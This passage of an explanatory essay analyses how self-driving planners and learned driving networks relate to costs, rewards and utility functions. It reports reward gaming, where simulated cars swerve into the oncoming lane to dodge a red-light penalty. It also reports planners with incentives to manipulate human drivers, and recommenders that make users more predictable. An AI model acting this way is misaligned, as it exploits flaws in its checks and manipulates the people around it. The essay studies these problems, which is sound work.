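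*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that estimates the other driver's characteristics during the drive. The car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through, and probes whether a driver is attentive. Knowing more about the driver helps the car to choose, but the formula on the 2016 poster also rewards information directly. The reward for each step is the reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the driver plus a weight times the reward for reaching its goal. A planner could instead value information only for the better choices it allows, but it would have to simulate what it might learn and how it would replan afterwards.

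*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the robot's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver's actions. To keep the calculation manageable, the engineers had each robot car consider its influence on one human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. The car can therefore have an instrumental incentive to influence that driver's speed but not the speed of the driver behind her, although both may have to brake.

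Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to remove such an incentive, using the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts it chooses affect users' opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and easier to predict. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The equivalent for a car is to score a merge against the speed the other driver would have had without the merge, which is close to what PDM-Closed does with its constant-speed forecast. This removes the incentive to make the other driver brake, but a car that never counts on anyone making room may wait a very long time. Dragan mentions cars that never get to merge onto a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops.

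*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) keeps the model of the other driver and adds her inconvenience, multiplied by a weight λ, to the robot's cost. In the lane-change example, if merging inconveniences her by 5, its cost is 2 + 5λ, and the planner waits instead once λ exceeds 0.8. Engineers can estimate λ from how people drive or set it higher, which the paper suggests particularly for cars without passengers. The chain of arrows through her speed remains, so the planner still has an incentive to influence her, but it now has a reason to avoid inconveniencing her as well as a reason to make her brake.

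### Treating a plan as evidence

The arrow from a car's plan to another driver's behaviour has to represent the plan's effect on that behaviour. Recordings of human traffic don't show this effect directly, because people decide when to go partly based on what the other driver seems about to do.

In 1,000 invented encounters at a junction, the other driver is disposed to yield in 600 and not in 400. The recorded drivers can usually tell which, so they go in 95% of the yielding cases and 5% of the rest, or 570 + 20 = 590 times. The other driver yields in 570 of those 590 cases, or about 97%. If a planner instead makes the car go in all 1,000 encounters, and going doesn't change anyone's disposition, the other driver yields in 600, or 60%.

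Suppose that waiting carries a penalty of 8 and that going in front of a driver who doesn't yield carries an average penalty of 100, because one such attempt in ten ends in a collision. Using the 97% figure, the planner calculates an expected penalty of about 3.4 for going, so it goes, but the actual expected penalty is 40. From the same data, the planner would infer that if it waits, the chance that the other driver is disposed to yield is only 7%, even though waiting doesn't change that driver's disposition.

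Researchers have built predictors for questions of this form. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls the query "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" fundamental for planning in interactive traffic. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, object that a predictor trained on recordings treats the car's future trajectory as an observation. It therefore predicts what the other driver would do if she knew the car's plan in advance, though in reality she can react only to what the car has done so far.

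Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot's plan is instead to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. Using 10,000 simulation trials, they compared the behaviour predicted by conditioning on this plan with what happened when they made the robot execute it. The conditional prediction was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot executed the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when she did, she began to slow down much later than predicted.

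Tang and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real predictor, Trajectron++, a neural network that can take the car's planned trajectory as an input. Using the nuScenes collection of recorded traffic, they divided a six-second plan into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other road users' movements in the first two seconds. The last four seconds of the plan should contribute nothing, because nobody reacts to a movement that hasn't happened yet. But by one measure of position error, those four seconds accounted for nearly two-fifths of the average improvement. Their contribution fell to about zero when the researchers blocked the input that let the network look ahead.

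The usual accuracy tests can give the flawed network a higher score. On a measure of how much probability the predictor gives to what actually happened, the original network scored 13.4% better than a version that ignored the plan, and the corrected network only 4.8% better. The original predicts the recordings better because the recorded car's later movements contain clues about the other drivers. A planner choosing a new trajectory doesn't have those clues. Tang and colleagues didn't put either network in control of a car, so the experiment shows the leak but not how many bad decisions it would cause.

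Their correction also doesn't completely solve the junction example. Suppose the recorded drivers went because the other driver waved them through, but the recordings don't show the wave. A predictor that uses only movements up to the present would still learn that people tend to yield to a car that has just started to go. The correction removes information from the future, but not the influence of a cause missing from the data. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a model on an action doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action that nobody took. Engineers need causal assumptions, and sometimes experiments, to identify that response.

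One alternative is to model how every driver behaves from moment to moment and then override one of them. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does this by replacing one vehicle's accelerations with constant braking for five seconds and letting the simulated drivers around it react. The planner of Sadigh and colleagues also predicts what would follow if the car carried out a plan, so it doesn't treat the plan as evidence. But it shares part of the problem that Tang and colleagues describe. The modelled human computes her best response to the car's whole short plan, as if she already knew it, so the planner may predict that she will brake before she has seen any reason to.

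Philosophers discuss the same choice between probabilities as evidential versus causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect given that it is taken, P(outcome | action), while causal decision theory evaluates it by the outcomes it would cause, P(outcome | do(action)), where "do" means setting the action from outside. Tang and colleagues borrow this notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes the difference as one between seeing and doing. The planner that uses 97% seems to follow evidential decision theory, and the one that uses 60% seems to follow causal decision theory.

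A defender of evidential decision theory can reject the 97% figure too. It describes human drivers, who went because they saw a wave or a car slowing down, whereas this car goes because its solver found a low cost. Once the planner's inputs are known, the fact that "go" won the comparison gives no further evidence about the other driver, so the right conditional probability for this car is also 60%. Both theories therefore count it as a mistake for the planner to use the 97% figure, which treats the car as one of the recorded drivers.

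The theories do disagree if the other car runs the same software. Suppose two identical cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge and receive mirror-image inputs. Neither car's choice causes the other's, but the choices will almost certainly match. An evidential planner would treat going as a sign that both cars will go, so it would wait. A causal planner would treat the other car's choice as fixed. If the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 8 for waiting, it would go whenever it estimated less than a 0.8% chance that the other car would go, and the other car would do the same.

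### Whether a predictor has a goal

In a related dispute in the comments under the 2012 LessWrong post, one reader remarked that a question-answering system can make its answers right by changing the world instead of predicting it well, so its makers should prove that no feedback loop arises. The post's author dismissed the idea that a predictor has an implicit goal of making its predictions come true, saying that it comes from describing software in words like "want". The author argued that such a goal would be very hard to program even on purpose, and that existing prediction algorithms show no trace of it.

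The criterion of Everitt and colleagues helps here if we treat the prediction as the decision and its accuracy as the utility. When engineers fit a predictor to recorded traffic, the outcomes have already happened. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from the prediction to the outcome, and the predictor can't become more accurate by influencing the outcome. The author was right about this sort of system, having in mind an algorithm that takes in sequences and finds functions that approximate them.

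On the road, a forecast can influence what a pedestrian does. If the predictor forecasts that she will stay at the kerb, the planner keeps the car's speed, and she stays because a car is coming. If it forecasts that she will cross, the car stops and she crosses. Both forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling. Suppose the first turns out right 99% of the time and the second 90%. If engineers tried several versions of the predictor in working cars and kept the most accurate, they would favour the version that forecasts waiting. Their cars would then stop for fewer pedestrians, although nobody had chosen that and no part of the software represented it as a goal.

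*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a more deliberate case, in which an internet platform predicts what a user will do and then changes its own behaviour to push her towards the prediction. The paper treats these as separate steps, which supports the claim that predicting behaviour doesn't by itself involve influencing it. The car's planner acts on the forecast, but its cost function has no term for the forecast's accuracy, so it doesn't choose trajectories to make the forecast come true. The only pressure in that direction comes from engineers choosing between versions. They can avoid it by comparing the versions on drives where each one makes forecasts that the planner doesn't use.

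## Planners trained on a cost they do not consult while driving

PDM-Closed computes its score while driving, about ten times a second. Many newer driving systems are neural networks that turn a scene directly into an action or a trajectory, and the function engineers used to train them may not be in the car.

### Four places for the cost

At the pedestrian crossing, the expected costs were 10 for keeping speed, 4 for slowing down and 8 for stopping. Engineers can install the cost function in the car, as in the earlier examples. They can instead use it only in a simulator, to train a network until it usually slows down, and then install only the network in the car. They can also record human drivers at many crossings and fit a cost function or a network to their behaviour. Or they can keep the cost function in the car and apply it to futures predicted by a learned model.

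| Where the cost comes in | What happens on the road | What "the car's utility" could refer to |
|---|---|---|
| In the planner, at every step | A solver compares predicted costs | Minus the coded cost |
| In training only | A network maps the scene to an action | The training reward, or an objective that the network itself represents, if it has one |
| Inferred from human driving | A solver uses the fitted cost, or a network copies people | An estimate of what human drivers value |
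| On futures from a learned model | A solver compares that model's predictions | Minus the coded cost, applied to the model's states |

An engineer can tell these cars apart by editing the collision cost. The edit changes how the first and fourth cars drive the next time they replan, but the second drives as before until somebody retrains it. The third has a collision cost to edit only if the engineers fitted one, and human driving alone would not have settled which cost to fit.

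Some designs combine a coded reward with one from a separate model of human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) does this when training drivers by reinforcement learning, because policies that only maximise a coded reward can drive in ways people don't anticipate.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains the AI driver for its robotaxis. The driver practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and an AI "Critic" evaluates how well it drives. Waymo also trains large teacher networks and distils them into smaller student networks that fit in the car. The document doesn't specify whether the rewards train the teacher, the student or both.

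Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that, while the car is driving, checks each trajectory the network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer can override it, much as PDM-Closed's emergency brake can override the trajectory its planner has chosen. "The car's utility" could therefore mean the training reward, the Critic's judgements or the validation layer's limits. Waymo doesn't list the reward terms or their weights, so outsiders can't audit them as Knox and colleagues audited published rewards.

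Waymo (2026) has also announced a generative "world model" that produces synthetic camera and laser-scanner data. Waymo presents it as a simulator for training its driving software, rather than as a model the car uses to compare its options, which would be the fourth arrangement.

Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with a network that maps sensor input to controls. Fortune (2025) reports that the company made the switch for city driving in 2024 and completed it that September. *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, claims that training on human data gives the network values aligned with people's. His examples include briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He could be describing the third arrangement, but training on human data can mean either copying human trajectories or fitting a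 reward to them. In the quoted remark, he doesn't specify which Tesla does, or whether it adds a reward of its own.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, with Tesla as a company taking the end-to-end approach. The term "end-to-end" describes how information passes through a network and doesn't specify the training objective. Nvidia gives more detail about how it trained Alpamayo-R1, a driving model it described in 2025. The model learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for sound written reasoning and for driving consistently with that reasoning.

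Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record.

A student network can learn from a teacher trained on a reward without receiving that reward itself. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the teacher receives ready-made descriptions of the scene, while its students see only images. They learn by a method called DAgger, in which the student drives and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. During this training, the student's error is measured only by how far it departs from the teacher. In one comparison, this method passed a driving score of 60 in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images.

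### A driver trained on a reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver that learned without any recordings of people in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network of six million parameters controls them all. The network is rewarded for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and penalised for running red lights and stop signs and for accelerating harshly. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took under ten days on one eight-processor machine.

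The trained network contains no solver. It maps the scene to an action in a single pass, without predicting or scoring alternatives as separate steps. It still outperformed the best specialised systems on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, where it competed against the hand-designed planner of Dauner and colleagues.

The network can also respond to things much further ahead than PDM-Closed's four-second simulation reaches. When researchers blocked the road 156 metres away, the car took another route. We can predict this well by saying that the car wants to reach its destination and the road is blocked, although no part of the network was designed to compute the cost of either route.

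When the same network controlled every car and was set to prioritise safety, each car travelled more than three million kilometres on average between incidents. This result doesn't show that the network is safer than human drivers, because it saw simulated objects instead of camera images and every other driver was a copy of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* shows why the copies matter. Planners trained in a similar way had almost no at-fault collisions in traffic like that in their training, but did worse among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The reward was the same in both kinds of traffic.

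GIGAFLOW's engineers can still adjust the driver after training because the network takes the reward weights as inputs. Lowering the red-light weight makes the trained network more likely to run red lights. The network therefore uses the weights while driving, even though it doesn't compute the reward function.

Sisask et al., who trained smaller networks on a similar scheme, measured how such inputs affect driving. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but the rate levelled off above a weight of 0.25. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 19% of pairs would include such a car. The inputs clearly affect driving, but this doesn't show that the network multiplies each weight by a predicted penalty and adds up the results. The levelling-off could occur whether or not it does,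 since leaving the road may bring so little benefit that even a small penalty outweighs it.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

A network trained to maximise a reward may not have that reward as its own objective, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself be an optimiser with a different objective. That objective has to produce good scores in the situations that came up in training, but it can differ from the reward in other situations. For example, if every red light in training stood beside a white stop line, a planner that stopped at white lines would have earned as much reward as one that stopped at red lights.

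Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained network need not represent or seek reward.

Suppose that at the crossing an untrained network picks each of the three options a third of the time, for an average cost of 7.33. Slowing down has a cost 3.33 below average, so training makes it more likely. Keeping speed is 2.67 above average and stopping is 0.67 above, so training makes both less likely. Adding 100 to every cost would leave these differences unchanged, so the network would learn the same thing. After training, it has to output "slow down" for this scene, which it can do without storing 10, 4 or 8 anywhere.

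GIGAFLOW's training uses the difference between the reward the driver receives and the reward estimated by a second network, the critic. Training discards up to 80% of the driver's experience because the result was close to the critic's estimate. A car on an empty straight road can collect reward for being well centred in its lane but learn almost nothing from it, because the critic's estimate already included that reward.

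The two arguments rule out inferring a network's objective from its training code, but they do not prove that a given network's objective differs from its reward. A network that predicts the consequences of its actions and weighs them as the reward does might score best across varied traffic, and long training could then favour it.

Sisask et al. found behaviour that looks like evidence on this question. Their simulator marks a red light with a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for touching it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane, where there was no line, and passed the light without a penalty. In nearly all the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which the test simulator counted as a violation but theirs did not.

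The detour is a mismatch between the reward and what its designers meant. A planner that computed the same reward on the road could choose the same detour, so it isn't a mismatch between the reward and the network. The detour also doesn't show that the network represents the penalty. The network may have learned to keep away from red lines, or just to swing left at red lights when the way is clear. Engineers could test which it learned by extending the line across the oncoming lane without retraining. A car that avoids red lines would then stop or look for another way round, while a car that had only learned to swing left would drive over the line.

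Sisask et al. ran a test of this type on give-way lines. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, then repeated them with the lines hidden from the network. The car that gave way changed in one of the 63. The reward had no term for the lines, and the network had apparently learned to negotiate junctions without using them.

The same cars stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. An observer might infer a modest preference for politeness, but the reward had no term for politeness either.

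To show that a network represents an objective, researchers would need to find a quantity inside it that tracks how good or bad each option's consequences are, even in unfamiliar scenes. They would also need to show that changing this quantity directly makes the car switch options accordingly. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its actions.

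GIGAFLOW's critic gives low values to cars that take a corner too fast or are about to be hit, which makes it the closest thing in the system to a learned utility function. But the critic guides training, and a separate network chooses the actions. In an example from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a speeding car approaches a queue at a red light. The critic's estimate falls, but the driving network's output may stay the same if the car can't do anything about the danger.

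### What the world-model theorem covers

If a network has to predict consequences in order to drive well, it may resemble a planner more than its design suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. Their agent receives a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The agent sees the full state of an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. Its choices then determine the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

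√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. For example, to learn how often braking on a wet road causes a skid, an observer could have the agent choose between aiming for at most *k* skids in 100 attempts and aiming for more than *k*. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, so the value of *k* at which it switches is close to 100 times the probability of a skid. An agent that handles enough of these choices must have learned the probability, whatever its architecture.

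With δ at 0.1 and *n* at 101, the bound allows an error of up to 0.045 for a probability of 0.1. For the 0.001 probability of a collision when the car slows at the crossing, it allows an error of up to 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. Such rare transitions are often the ones that matter most in driving, but Richens and colleagues note that an agent need not learn them.

The theorem doesn't settle the case of a driver trained for a single objective, because nobody can test it on the other choices. An observer who knows the costs at the crossing and sees the car slow down learns only that the collision probability for slowing is below 0.005, because the same action can be best under many different models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned the probabilities at all.

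GIGAFLOW's driver falls between these cases. It has more than one goal, since it accepts different destinations and reward weights. But it can't receive the either-or goals used in the proof, and it can't see other drivers' intentions. Richens and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. It is unknown whether a similar result holds in traffic.

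The result from Richens and colleagues also concerns the network's counterpart of *g*, the forward model, whereas the dispute over utility is mostly about *h*. Their proof assumes that the observer knows the goal and uses it to recover the model. They add that an agent does not necessarily plan with the model encoded in its policy.

### A driver that searches with part of a cost

Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, describe a planner that does compute a cost while driving. They first train a network to reproduce the movements of recorded human drivers. While driving, the car simulates several possible futures. The network supplies actions for the car and everyone else, and a simulator called Waymax computes how the vehicles would move. A small learned classifier then estimates the probability of a collision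 or of leaving the road at each step. The cost of a future is the average of these probabilities.

Because Waymax is differentiable, the car can calculate how a small change in its acceleration or steering would alter the cost, and it adjusts its first action in the direction that lowers the cost. It then averages the adjusted actions from the different futures, weighting future *k* in proportion to exp(−cost_*k*/τ), so the lowest-cost future dominates when τ is small. The car can plan and carry out several actions this way before it replans.

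On recorded scenes in which the car knew only its destination, the network trained on human driving, used alone, collided in 13.8% of scenarios and was on average 2.99 metres from the human's position. With eight imagined futures of one second each, these figures fell to 4.4% and 1.28 metres. The off-road rate barely changed, from 7.8% to 7.6%.

Most of the gain came from comparing futures. Comparing four futures without the gradient adjustment cut collisions to 6.2%, and adding the adjustment cut them to 5.1%. With a single future, the adjustment made almost no difference. Nachkov and colleagues also report errors 16.9 times smaller than the network's own, but the cost in that experiment measured distance from the recorded human trajectory, which a car on a real road wouldn't have.

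The cost this car minimises has no term for reaching the destination. Nachkov and colleagues left it out because the destination may lie beyond the planning horizon, and they rely on the human-trained network to set the pace. On an empty road, standing still would score as well as driving. The car moves because every future it compares comes from that network, which learned from people who were driving somewhere. Minus *h* is therefore a utility function for only part of the car's behaviour, and the rest comes from the candidate generator.

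Averaging complicates the description further. If the car steers left around a parked van in one future and right in another with the same cost, the average of the two steers it toward the van. New observations or random sampling will usually break the tie when the car next replans, but the action it takes isn't necessarily the lowest-cost one it considered.

Two of the methods in the comparison were trained directly to avoid collisions and road departures, and they generally did better on those measures. One, PiDT, collided in 1.9% of scenarios and left the road in 3.0%. The comparison is uneven because these methods can use information that Nachkov and colleagues' car doesn't receive. Still, consulting a cost while driving doesn't guarantee that a car will do better on it than a network that used the cost only in training.

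### Keeping the cost explicit

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general version of such a planner in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores them, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. He compares this to model predictive control, so the design matches the LessWrong post's *h*(*g*(*x*)) with a learned *g*. The designers fix part of the cost, and the rest comes from a trainable critic that estimates future costs. The system can also train a reactive network on the results of its searches, after which the system would handle familiar situations without consulting the cost.

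LeCun claims that explicit objectives make such systems steerable, because designers can set the costs and add others as guardrails. This is largely right for a driving planner, since editing a weight changes how the car drives without retraining. Designers could add a new penalty to Nachkov and colleagues' car in the same way, if something in the simulation can detect the penalized event.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved. Someone has to write a fixed cost function that produces the motives people want, and LeCun doesn't explain how to do this for a motive like concern for others. Also, because the critic is learned, its estimates in new situations may not match the fixed cost it was trained to predict.

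The second point applies to any car with a short planning horizon. Suppose one plan has a coded cost of 2 within the horizon and another has a coded cost of 4. Their true later costs are 10 and 4, but the critic estimates them as 3 and 4. The planner compares estimated totals of 5 and 8 and picks the first plan, although its true total is 12 and the second plan's is 8. The error is in the critic's estimate, so the designers would not find it by reading the coded cost.

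Byrnes was writing about machines with far wider abilities than a car's, and a driving cost is easier to write than concern for others. Even so, Sisask et al. report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a line on the road. Until someone writes one, neither a training reward nor a cost used while driving can be based directly on whether the car gave way. Sisask et al. suggest learning that behaviour from human drivers instead.
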